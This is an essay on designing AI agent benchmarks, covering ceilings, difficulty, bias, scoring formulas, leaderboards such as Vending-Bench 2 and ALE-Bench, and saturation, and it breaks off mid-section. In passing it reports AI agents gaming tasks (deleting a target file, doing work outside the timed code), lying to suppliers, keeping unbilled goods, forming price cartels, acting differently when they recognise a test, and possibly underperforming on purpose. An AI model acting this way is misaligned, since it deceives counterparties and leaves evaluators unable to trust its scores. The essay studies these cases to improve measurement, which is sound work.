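# How to Design an Agent Benchmark with a High Ceiling, Real Difficulty and No Bias Toward Particular Systems

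## What an agent benchmark consists of and what is asked of it

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line, reading the results, and choosing its next action. An agent benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks, an environment in which agents act, and a rule for scoring the results. In SWE-bench Verified, for instance, agents get bug reports from popular Python projects, and a program runs each project's tests on the repaired code. Terminal-Bench consists of technical tasks at a command line, such as building the Linux kernel from source.

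Developers use benchmark scores to see whether a new version is better than the last, buyers use them to choose between products, and governments use them to judge whether a model is dangerous. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that such benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

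A good agent benchmark can still measure improvement in the strongest systems, is hard because of the ability it tests, and does not favour one system for reasons unrelated to that ability. Most of the difficulty in building one comes from meeting these requirements with a setup simple enough for anyone to run.

### One task from start to finish

In a small invented task, an agent has to repair a program that totals invoices but gives the wrong sum whenever a customer has a discount.

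The environment is a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet connection that holds the program, its tests and a Python installation. Every run should start from a fresh copy, because material left over from earlier runs can help the agent. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts.

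The model takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a file on its own. The harness is the software that lets it act. It builds a prompt from the task description, lists the available tools, carries out the tool calls that the model writes, and adds the results to the next prompt. It also shortens the accumulated text when necessary and eventually ends the run. Some authors call this software a scaffold. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes it from the evaluation harness, which sets up the tasks, records the runs and verifies the results. "Harness" alone usually refers to the agent's software.

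The model sends a request to read the invoice file, and the harness returns the contents. The model then requests a test run, and one test fails. It rewrites the faulty line, reruns the tests, which now pass, and writes that the bug is gone.

The agent does all this within a budget, say thirty actions and ten minutes. *AgentSLABench* (2026) sets strict limits on processor cores, memory, time and network access for each task, and a run that exceeds them immediately fails. One retail task allows 180 seconds and 8 GB of memory. If a ten-minute limit is enforced this way, an agent that would have found the right repair in minute eleven scores zero, the same as an agent that would never have found it. That makes sense if speed is part of the job, but otherwise the time limit adds an unintended test of speed.

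The grader for the invoice program can be a short script that runs tests the agent never saw and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The agent's closing message does not affect the score. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of a run, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Tasks such as writing a good market report have no test suite, so they need a person or a second language model as the grader.

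Turning grades into a score takes one more decision. Models behave differently from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task. Suppose the agent repairs the program in 75% of attempts. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (a measure known as pass@3) is

$$1 - 0.25^3 \approx 0.98,$$

and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is

$$0.75^3 \approx 0.42.$$

The same agent can therefore have a headline score of 42%, 75% or 98% on the same task. The highest figure is relevant to a programmer who can discard bad attempts, and the lowest to a company whose customers see every attempt.

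These figures depend on more than the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), another survey, treats a score as the result of a model and harness together. A different budget or grader would also change the score.

### High ceiling, real difficulty, no bias

The ceiling is the highest level of ability at which a slightly better system still gets a higher score. Above it, improvement leaves no trace. The code-review company Qodo ran into a low ceiling when it tried Claude Opus 4.5. As Anthropic tells it, Qodo's tests were coding problems for the model to answer in one go, the new model looked unimpressive on them, and its gains on longer work showed only after Qodo built an agentic test. (Anthropic makes the model, so it has an interest in this explanation.)

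Real difficulty means that systems fail for want of the ability under test. CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of published computational research, fell short of this. Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on it. An Anthropic researcher then found a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", ambiguous task descriptions, and tasks whose random element made an exact reproduction impossible. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Of the 58 points that the model had missed, 53 had little to do with reproducing research. (The two remedies came together, so nobody can say from these figures how much each contributed.)

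It is easy to mistake low scores for difficulty, and one formal definition does so. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, define the difficulty of a benchmark as the gap between a perfect score and the accuracy of the best existing model:

$$\text{difficulty} = 1 - \max_m \text{accuracy}(m).$$

If Opus 4.5 was the best model on CORE-Bench, this formula gives 0.58 before the repairs and 0.05 after them, although the research to reproduce was the same. The formula measures headroom, the room left for scores to rise. Headroom is worth having, but a broken grader can also create a lot of it by lowering scores.

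Bias is a difference in systems' scores that does not come from the ability being tested. AssistantBench, a set of web errands, includes an instruction not to guess. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search agents' logs and found that this instruction lowered some models' accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes had the information it needed but gave no answer because it was unsure whether the information was enough. A model more likely to answer would get the point with the same web pages.

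Whether that is bias depends on what AssistantBench is meant to test. If it tests finding things on the web, the result is biased, but if it tests judging when the evidence is good enough, Opus 4.1 lost those points fairly. Difficulty also depends on purpose. METR's *Desiderata*, a list of what that research organisation wanted from tasks for testing dangerous abilities, rules out tasks that are hard "for incidental reasons", yet treats trouble with Python installations, messy data and unhelpful search results as desirable. METR wanted to test a general ability to get things done in the world, which includes coping with a broken installation. In a benchmark of algorithm design, the same broken installation would be a defect.

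Designers therefore have to write down the ability being tested before they can apply two of the three criteria. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls for a precise definition in advance, including what evaluators have left out. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies. It is mainly about tests without tools, but this recommendation applies equally to agents.

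### Why evaluators want one simple setup

A fixed, simple setup makes scores comparable, which they often aren't otherwise. Kapoor and colleagues checked nine agent benchmarks against a list of current models and found that four or more of those models had ever been run in the same harness on only two of the benchmarks. Their own common setup cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours, and its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than two dollars each.

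Researchers are also more likely to use a benchmark if it is simple. In an earlier essay, *Successful language model evals*, Jason Wei, who had built two fairly popular benchmarks, listed what the successful ones had in common. They had enough examples to keep noise down (Wei suggests at least 1,000), few mistakes in the answers, and a single number as the result. They were easy to run, tested something people cared about, and did not saturate too soon. Most importantly, the grading was correct, since a researcher who disagrees with one grade may dismiss the whole benchmark. Wei thinks BIG-Bench never caught on, despite giving plenty of signal, because it needed two kinds of infrastructure and took a long time to run. Wei also thinks the first version of HELM had too many metrics. Wei would have liked everyone to use one common prompt, and was willing to accept its imperfections for the sake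 of consistency.

This carries over to agents only in part, for two reasons. First, Wei was thinking of question sets like MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school arithmetic), where one more example costs little. Second, the essay defines success by adoption, meaning that important papers use a test and the community trusts it. A benchmark can meet both conditions even if its scores depend on a file path that the task description omits.

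A better argument for simplicity is that it makes the result easier to trust, because outsiders can see that the designers could not have arranged the result they wanted. Every arbitrary choice, such as the wording of the prompt, the list of tools, the time limit or the weight of each task, weakens that assurance. Six choices with two options each make 64 possible benchmarks. If two systems are close, one may well come first on some of the 64 and the other on the rest. A designer who tries several and publishes the one that seems most sensible can then tilt the result without intending to, which statisticians call p-hacking.

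Simplicity does not remove the problem entirely, because a single common prompt is itself a choice. As further protection, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record every change to the setup with its reason and effect, and to test changes on different items from those used for the final score. It also counts preregistration (fixing the plan before collecting any data) as best practice. A complicated benchmark with that kind of record deserves more trust than a simple one without it, though it takes more work to check.

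Keeping a benchmark simple conflicts with the three criteria. A high ceiling requires long tasks, which are expensive. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one of its own experiments at about $1,000 and one of Anthropic's at about $20,000. At those prices, Wei's 1,000 examples would cost at least a million dollars per model. Open-ended tasks also give noisier scores, and with only a few runs, the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents. A single interface for all models suits some better than others.

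### Three questions behind one score

How to settle these conflicts depends on what the score is for. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) traces much of the confusion about benchmarks to people treating different purposes as interchangeable. Anyone who wants to compare or judge agents needs to keep three questions separate.

One use of an agent benchmark is to find out which of two models is better under equal conditions. Freedom from bias matters most here, because bias produces a clear ranking that may be wrong without looking wrong, while a low ceiling produces a near-tie that readers can see is inconclusive. Everyone agrees that both models must be graded the same way. It is less obvious what else must be equal. For example, giving both models the same prompt differs from giving each a prompt that works well for it. The International Network for Advanced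 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves that choice to the purpose of the comparison.

Another question is what the best available system can do. Answering it requires a benchmark with a high ceiling. Equal treatment hardly matters, so each system should get the harness, tools and budget that suit it. Average scores are also of limited use. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, and it succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. This cost roughly $1,000, of which $25 went on development and the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. A benchmark with a $100 limit per task would have recorded a failure. A single success shows that something is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would work, so they recommend reporting success rates per dollar or over many attempts where feasible.

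The hardest question is whether a system is below some level of risk. Failure is the reassuring result here, so real difficulty matters most, meaning that the agent must have failed because it lacks the ability. A high ceiling matters much less, since nobody needs to know how far a system is above the risk threshold before acting. The benchmark does need to distinguish between systems close to the threshold, and people need to agree on that threshold beforehand. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, give an invented example from computer security, in which the threshold is code that spreads through a network and does damage in 10% of attempts. False successes also do harm, because they lead to needless restrictions. The same paper cites a debugging task on which an AI system got a nearly perfect score by deleting the file that its output had to match.

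METR hoped for a set of tasks so broad that an agent making very little progress on any of them would seem very unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk. But *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests establish only a lower bound on a model's ability, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited its best performance. It cites GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws in one security benchmark and 71% after other researchers gave it a better harness. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which better elicitation improved models as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

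The disagreement is narrower than it looks for misuse by people, because Barnett and Thiergart grant that evaluators then need only be better than the attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, which is difficult but possible in principle. The disagreement remains wide for a system that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator found or do badly on purpose during the test. In either case, a low score from a common harness that nobody adapted to the model is weak evidence of safety, even if it is good evidence for ranking that model against another.

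## Building a score that can keep rising

How much improvement a benchmark can measure depends partly on its tasks and partly on its scoring formula, which is much easier to change. Suppose four agents plan the same delivery route, where shorter is better, and an experienced human planner's route is 100 km.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of route | 125 km | 100 km | 80 km | 79 km |
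| Pass or fail (100 km or less passes) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative to the human, capped at 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative to the human, no cap | 0.80 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| Contests won against the other three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Pass/fail and the capped ratio both stop rising at the human's level, so B, C and D tie, even though C's route is 20 km shorter than B's. The uncapped ratio shows the difference. Counting wins also ranks the agents correctly, but it gives D's 1 km lead over C the same weight as C's 20 km lead over B.

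Real benchmarks lose information in the same way. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks and found that much of their saturation, where the best systems' scores are too close to rank, came from the scoring rather than the tasks.

### Share of tasks passed

Most agent benchmarks give each task a 1 or a 0 and report the average:

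$$p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \text{SE}(p) \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The second formula gives the standard error, which is roughly how much the score would typically change if the designers had drawn a different set of similar tasks. The score's main advantage is that a percentage is easy to understand. However, it cannot rise above 100%, and with few tasks it is imprecise even at much lower values.

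Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks from scientists' own research work, has plenty of room at the top: the first release put Claude Opus 5 in the lead with 30.0%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.4%. But with 70 tasks, the standard error of a 30% score is about 5.5 points, and that of the difference between these two scores about 7.4 points. The lead of 7.6 points is therefore about one standard error. (Comparing the models task by task would probably narrow the uncertainty somewhat, since both faced the same tasks.)

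A pass also hides how good the solution was. When Hu reran Terminal-Bench, models that tied on pass/fail differed more than tenfold on the quantity that the tests discarded. Hu recommends graded credit instead of the usual remedy for a saturated benchmark, which is a harder version with a higher bar for passing. On the same tasks, a higher bar only moves the point at which everyone ties.

### The effective ceiling

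The highest score that an agent can honestly reach is usually below 100%, because some tasks are broken. Suppose a share $b$ of the tasks rejects every correct solution and a share $a$ accepts anything at all. An agent that solves a share $p$ of the sound tasks then scores

$$\text{score} = a + (1 - a - b)\,p.$$

The scale runs from $a$ to $1-b$ instead of from 0 to 1. If 5% of 500 tasks are impossible to pass and none are too lenient, the highest possible score is 95%, or 475 tasks. Two agents scoring 93% and 94% have passed 465 and 470 tasks, so they can gain only ten and five more. The standard error of each score is about five tasks, so the one-point gap is weak evidence that the second agent is better. Designers also usually don't know $b$ exactly, and if it is really 6%, the agent at 94% has already passed every task that can be passed.

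A score above the effective ceiling should worry the designers. An agent that scores 97% on this benchmark has passed at least ten tasks that no legitimate solution can pass. Either the estimate of broken tasks is too high, or the agent has seen the expected answers or exploited a flaw in the grader.

SWE-bench Verified suffered from both broken tests and leaked answers. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports flawed tests and signs that models had met the benchmark's material in training, and recommends another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Some of the tests rejected repairs that worked. Correcting such tests would raise the effective ceiling, but it might not rescue the ranking. In Hu's analysis, neighbours in the top ten differed by less than the tests' errors, and correcting the errors reshuffled them no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes.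 (How designers find broken tasks is a matter for a later section.)

A task can also have a low ceiling without containing a mistake, if the instructions leave out something that the grader expects. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for any task with input $X$ and desired output $Y$:

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the desired output before reading the task, and $I(X;Y)$ is how much of that uncertainty reading the task removes. A fully specified proof has $R^* = 1$. When $R^*$ is lower, part of the shortfall comes from facts the designer could have supplied, such as the required file format, and the rest comes from matters of taste that have no fixed answer. Better instructions remove only the first part. Because $R^*$ is a share of information rather than a pass rate, an $R^*$ of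 0.9 does not mean a top score of 90%.

Majumdar's comparison of existing benchmarks fits this idea. Scores cluster near perfect on mathematics benchmarks with exact checking, but well below that on most writing benchmarks and on ambiguous question sets such as Natural Questions. This evidence is suggestive at most, because today's models might share a weakness at writing that later models will not have.

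### Scores relative to people

A human baseline gives a number some meaning outside the benchmark. If $q$ is the agent's result, $q_{\text{human}}$ the human one and $q_0$ the result of doing nothing useful, the score is

$$h = \frac{q - q_0}{q_{\text{human}} - q_0},$$

or $\min(1, h)$ with a cap. METR's time horizon, which the next section explains, uses people in a different way, by putting tasks on a scale of human working time.

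A cap on each task's score sets the ceiling at whatever the chosen people could do. ARC-AGI-3, the subject of a later section, has one. Caps are useful because averages without them can be absurd. An agent that fails nine tasks out of ten and does the tenth twenty times as well as a person averages 200% of human performance. With a cap it scores 10%, which describes its performance much better.

Logarithms offer a way out of this. One simple version sets a low anchor and a high anchor for each task and scores the result by

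$$s = \frac{\log(q/q_{\text{low}})}{\log(q_{\text{high}}/q_{\text{low}})}.$$

On a log-ratio scale with anchors at 10 and 40, a result of 20 scores 0.5, 40 scores 1 and 80 scores 1.5. Each doubling adds half a point, so one very high result dominates the average less easily. A result of zero would score minus infinity, so the designer has to clip the scale at the bottom. Clipping the top as well would bring back a ceiling, though the designer can set it far above current systems. Hu proposes a clipped log-ratio score of this general kind, with dated anchors and with cost reported separately. The dates matter because the best known result on a task can change. These scores are harder to interpret, since few readers have a feeling for a log-ratio of 0.7.

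### ALE-Bench

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) shows how a benchmark with open-ended tasks can still have a score that stops rising. It uses 40 problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest, a Japanese programming competition that attracts about 1,000 participants each time. In one problem, a program has two seconds of computing time per case to choose a prescribed number of pickup and delivery requests from a large set and plan as short a tour as it can, making each pickup before its delivery. Finding the true optimum is infeasible for problems like this, so contestants spend between four hours and two weeks improving their programs.

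An agent gets the same conditions. It reads the problem, writes a program, tries it on practice cases and uses the scores to revise it. When the agent submits the program, the benchmark runs it on hidden cases. The benchmark specifies a standard type of Amazon cloud machine because the same program would find better routes in two seconds on a faster processor.

Each problem yields three numbers. The raw score, such as the length of the tour, has no known limit. The rank is the place the agent would have taken among the human contestants. "Performance" converts that rank to a scale like that of chess ratings, typically between 0 and 3500, so that results from different problems can be averaged.

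Imajuku and colleagues call the benchmark open-ended and expect it to remain useful after AI systems overtake the best human experts. This holds for the raw score but not for performance, which depends only on rank among a fixed set of people. Once an agent's program would have won the contest, a better program gets the same performance. Better programs are often possible, since contestants often beat the winning score when they keep working after the contest ends. To measure improvement beyond first place, a designer has to report the raw scores as well, which are on a different scale for every problem.

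How a benchmark combines scores across problems matters almost as much. In the original one-shot tests, OpenAI's o3 had an average performance of 1044, against 1260 for people. AtCoder's own rating, which gives extra weight to a contestant's best results, put the same model at 1456, against a human average of 1414. Whether o3 beat the average contestant therefore depends on the formula. The rating suits people because the organisers want to encourage them to take part and take risks. Imajuku and colleagues recommend the plain average for AI systems, since they all attempt the same fixed list of problems.

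Those results are from June 2025, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested. By November 2026, nearly half of the runs that Hu re-scored beat the median human. Contest scores still separated the top ten agents, but all ten tied when graded only on whether they beat the median human. The problems were still hard enough to rank the agents, and a designer who had kept only the pass/fail result would have discarded a benchmark that still worked.

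Even so, ALE-Bench has a weakness that no scoring formula can fix. All 40 problems come from public contests held before May 2025, so the training data of newer models may include discussions of the winning methods.

### Money, speed and other open-ended quantities

Some benchmarks skip the human comparison and report the measured quantity itself. For running speed, this is usually the speed-up, which is the original program's running time divided by that of the agent's version. Speed-up has no fixed maximum, although every computation needs some minimum of work. Timings vary between machines, and an agent can also game the measurement. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative investigation by peralice (2026), describes a task of this kind in which the model did an unusual amount of the work outside the timed part of the program.

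The best human result so far is a poor estimate of the best possible one. In the puzzle game TIS-100, players try to write tiny programs that use as few steps, processors and instructions as possible. Players had competed on a public leaderboard for a decade when Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 language models the game and its manual but not the leaderboard. In 18 of the 55 puzzles, the models found a total of 133 new combinations of these three counts that no earlier solution matched or beat on all three. Within days, players had improved on most of them. A score capped at the human record would have missed these improvements, and the meaning of a score measured against the current record would have changed within a week. However, three counts that trade off against each other do not give the single ranking that readers want.

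### Vending-Bench 2

Money has the advantage that everyone can read it. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is the work of a company that has AI agents run simulated and real businesses. It gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for one year. The agent searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock into the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the weather, the season, the day of the week and the price. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row is out. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the average bank balance at the end of $R$ runs:

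$$\bar{B} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} B_r.$$

Andon Labs designed the simulation to have no ceiling. In principle, a sufficiently clever agent could find extremely valuable goods to sell and make an almost unlimited amount. A more realistic reference point is the company's estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, though this figure does not come from people playing the simulation. *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites the estimate as a sign of how much models still have to improve.

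In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, about a quarter of that estimate. GPT-6 Astra followed with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the standings. So the benchmark has plenty of room. Its resolution is another matter. The leaderboard of September 2026 gave these averages over five runs:

| Model | Average balance | Spread |
|---|---|---|
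| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |

The $245 gap between the two Claude models is far too small to be meaningful. Whether the other gaps are significant depends on what the ± represents. If it is the standard error of the average, Astra's $4,333 lead over Opus 5 is about 1.8 standard errors, just below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If it is the standard deviation of single runs, the lead is about four standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real difference. Benchmark designers should always label which one their leaderboard shows.

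If Gemini 4 Carbon's runs vary about as much as Astra's, the $970 gap between them is inconclusive whether the ± is a standard deviation or a standard error. For a true gap of that size to equal two standard errors, each model would need about ten runs in the first case and nearly fifty in the second. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of one Astra run at $810, so the Astra runs alone would cost about $8,000 or $40,000. GPT-6 Sol costs only $104 a run and averaged $14,428, which shows why it is useful to print the cost next to the score.

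Long simulations are noisy because an early mistake can affect results for the rest of the simulated year. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which introduced the first version of the benchmark, found that every model had runs that broke down. For instance, a model would misread a delivery schedule and then loop through increasingly irrelevant messages. These breakdowns had no clear connection with the model's memory filling up.

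The choice of average also matters when a few runs are disastrous. Suppose one agent ends four runs with $20,000 and a fifth with $500, while another ends all five with $15,000. The first agent has the higher arithmetic mean, $16,100, but its geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the balances) is only about $9,600, compared with $15,000 for the second. The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard offers both means. The arithmetic mean suits someone who runs many machines and cares about total profit, while the geometric mean suits someone who has one machine and needs to avoid a disastrous run.

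A score in dollars also rewards any way of making money, including dishonest ones. The agent is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged the lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been billed for. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows deliberate invention, and by that standard all three newly tested models lied. Astra never lied and still earned more than any of them, so the simulation does not require dishonesty. But the balance doesn't show which profits came from honest trading. If the benchmark is supposed to measure running a business well, it needs a second measure for conduct.

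Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. According to 新智元, it recognised the benchmark and recalled from the published paper how the simulation calculates demand. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test, so it placed only small orders and missed wholesale discounts. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the poor result, since the model also bargained weakly. Still, some of the gap between Fable 5.2 and the leaders may come from different reactions to being tested, which is a bias unless the benchmark is meant to measure those reactions.

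The bottom of an open-ended scale needs as much thought as the top. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents run real businesses with real money, and the score is actual profit. For the results published in December 2026, three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen had lost money by the end. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. An agent that did nothing would have scored higher than all three. Profit has no upper limit, but over 77 hours it mostly ranked the models by how little they spent.

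### Ratings from head-to-head contests

Contests avoid the need for any outside standard, because the opponents supply the difficulty. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

On the Elo scale, a lead of 191 points means winning three games out of four. As the agents improve, so do their opponents, and the scale has no top. But it can still fail to separate the best agents. If they play a simple game perfectly, they always draw. If an agent wins every game, no finite rating fits it, and two agents with such records can't be ranked until they play each other.

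When games are expensive to run, agents play few of them and their ratings are noisy. An agent that plays four games and wins three has an estimated lead of 191 points over its opponent, but the 95% confidence interval for its winning rate runs from about 19% to 99%. In rating points, that range runs from about 250 behind to almost 900 ahead.

Ratings are also hard to interpret. Adding 500 points to every agent's rating changes none of the predictions, so a rating can only be interpreted relative to its pool of opponents. To compare this year's agents with last year's, someone has to keep the old ones running.

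Opponents also change what an agent has to do. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location, GPT-6 Sol won three games out of four but averaged only $10,530, almost $4,000 less than it made alone. Opus 5.5 finished slightly ahead of Grok 4.7, although Grok had made $1,300 more in the solo runs. With four games, that reversal may well be chance. Contests also open a way to cheat that solo tasks lack: in an earlier round, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. (The arena reports money and not ratings, but agents in a rated contest could help each other too.)

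### How common saturation is, and what goes with it

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 benchmarks for language models. Most were sets of questions, with some recent agent tasks among them. Their index depends on whether the gap between the best and the fifth-best model is large compared with the uncertainty of the scores. With $s_1$ and $s_5$ for those two scores and $n$ for the number of test items, the calculation is

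$$\text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}_\Delta}\right)^2\right].$$

The index ranges from near 0, when the top five are clearly separated, to near 1, when they are practically tied. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

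The formula uses $\sqrt{n}$ where a textbook would use $n$. Akhtar and colleagues chose it so that a few enormous test sets would not dominate the results, but the number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on this choice. For a benchmark with 500 tasks on which the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 76%, the index is 0.90 ("very high") with $\sqrt{n}$ but 0.10 ("low") with $n$. In the study's own check, switching from $\sqrt{n}$ to $n$ left only 18% of the benchmarks in the same one of its five categories, though their order hardly changed. The ranking from least to most saturated is therefore more trustworthy than the headline finding that nearly half are saturated.

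When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together, a benchmark's youth and a large test set were most consistently associated with slower saturation. The age effect is modest. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 43% were saturated, against 55% of those older than five years, and the trend on its own was not statistically significant. The size effect is partly built into the index, because a larger test set reduces the standard error, which lowers the index even if the scores stay the same. Using more tasks is still good advice because it makes small differences visible. Benchmarks assembled by experts also resisted saturation better than others of similar age, although age differences between the groups make this less certain.

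Several popular safeguards made no measurable difference. Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, open-ended answers did no better than multiple choice, and generating items from templates did not matter. Benchmarks in several languages looked more durable, but mostly because they were younger. The result on private tests is the weakest, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. That is too few to show that secrecy is useless, and secrecy is also meant to keep the answers out of the training data.

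For the same reason, an open-ended answer format does not make the score open-ended. An essay or a program can take any form and still be graded 1 or 0. The study's formula for the standard error assumes an average over a fixed set of items, so it is of little use for profits or ratings, but the idea still applies if the measured spread between runs replaces that formula. On the September leaderboard of Vending-Bench 2, the gap between first and fifth place was $6,468, more than three standard errors on either reading of the ±. The index is then practically zero, even though some neighbours on the list cannot be told apart.

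A high index does not show why the top models have similar scores. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark "saturated" only if its best scores are also near the ceiling, and "stagnated" if the models' scores are merely close together. But the index uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish five models stuck at 40% from five at 99%. The scores of models stuck at 40% may spread out again when someone invents a better training method or the designers repair the grader.

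Scores near the top of a sound benchmark may simply mean that the models can now do the task. Akhtar and colleagues therefore advise designers to decide at the start when to revise, extend or retire a benchmark. For a company that wants an agent to process refunds correctly, a test on which every candidate gets full marks is good news, and the company can choose the cheapest one.

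## Choosing how hard the tasks are and how many to use

Even a good scoring formula is of little use if every system fails every task or passes all of them. Designers are usually advised to err on the hard side. Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, gives this advice in the essay *How to Build Good Benchmarks*. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, by shash42, cites that essay as an example of telling designers to make scores as low as possible at launch.

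The main argument for this is that models improve quickly, so a benchmark that starts at 60% may have little room left by the time other researchers adopt it. When SWE-bench came out in 2023, the best model solved 1.96% of its 2,294 tasks, and SWE-bench and its descendants remained standard tests of coding agents for more than two years.

### The cost of starting at zero

SWE-bench's launch score was 1.96%, or 45 of its 2,294 tasks. In ProgramBench, agents write entire programs. According to Snorkel AI's interview with John Yang, who released the benchmark, every frontier model had a pass rate of 0% at launch, and a GPT model scored above zero about a week later. During that week, the pass rate could not have helped anyone choose between those models.

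A zero also says less about a model than it seems to. If a model has a chance $p$ of passing each of $N$ tasks, it fails all of them with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest pass rate that a score of zero leaves plausible:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

For 100 tasks this is about 3%. If two models have true success rates of 0.2% and 1%, there is a 30% chance that both score zero on those 100 tasks, even though one rate is five times the other.

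Running each task several times helps only in part, because tasks differ. A model might reliably solve 3% of tasks of this kind, but if the benchmark happened to include none of those, rerunning it would never reveal that ability. Zero passes in six runs of 100 tasks would lower the upper limit on the model's pass rate to 0.5% only if all the tasks were alike. Graded credit, such as the share of hidden tests that a program passes, can separate models that all score zero on full passes. The designers then have to decide whether a program that passes 90% of its tests is nearly right or useless.

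shash42 has a different objection to aiming for low launch scores, which is that they describe models before anyone has tried to do well on the benchmark. Developers will start trying as soon as it becomes popular. PostTrainBench, for example, gives an agent ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small language model. The two leading agents mostly did this by finding text that a stronger model had produced and training the small model on it. This raises scores, but it isn't the research ability that people take PostTrainBench to measure, and it wouldn't help a developer whose model is already the strongest.

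shash42 would rather have designers minimise the score that remains after a serious attempt to raise it. Before release, they can tune prompts and harnesses, train a small model on similar tasks, or ask a coding agent to look for shortcuts. If a few lines of prompting are enough to get a high score, the benchmark was never hard. (Designers can also get a low launch score by removing every task that a current model solves, which causes problems that a later section covers.)

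Press's advice still largely holds, but this changes how to apply it. A score of 2% after a month of tuning is much better evidence of difficulty than 2% from a quick first run. Tuning doesn't solve the problem of zeros, however, because a benchmark can be free of shortcuts and still be too hard to rank systems.

### How much each task tells

A simple model from educational testing gives a more exact idea of how hard tasks should be. It puts a system's ability $\theta$ and a task's difficulty $b$ on the same scale, and the chance of a pass depends on the difference:

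$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. One more unit of ability raises it to 73%.

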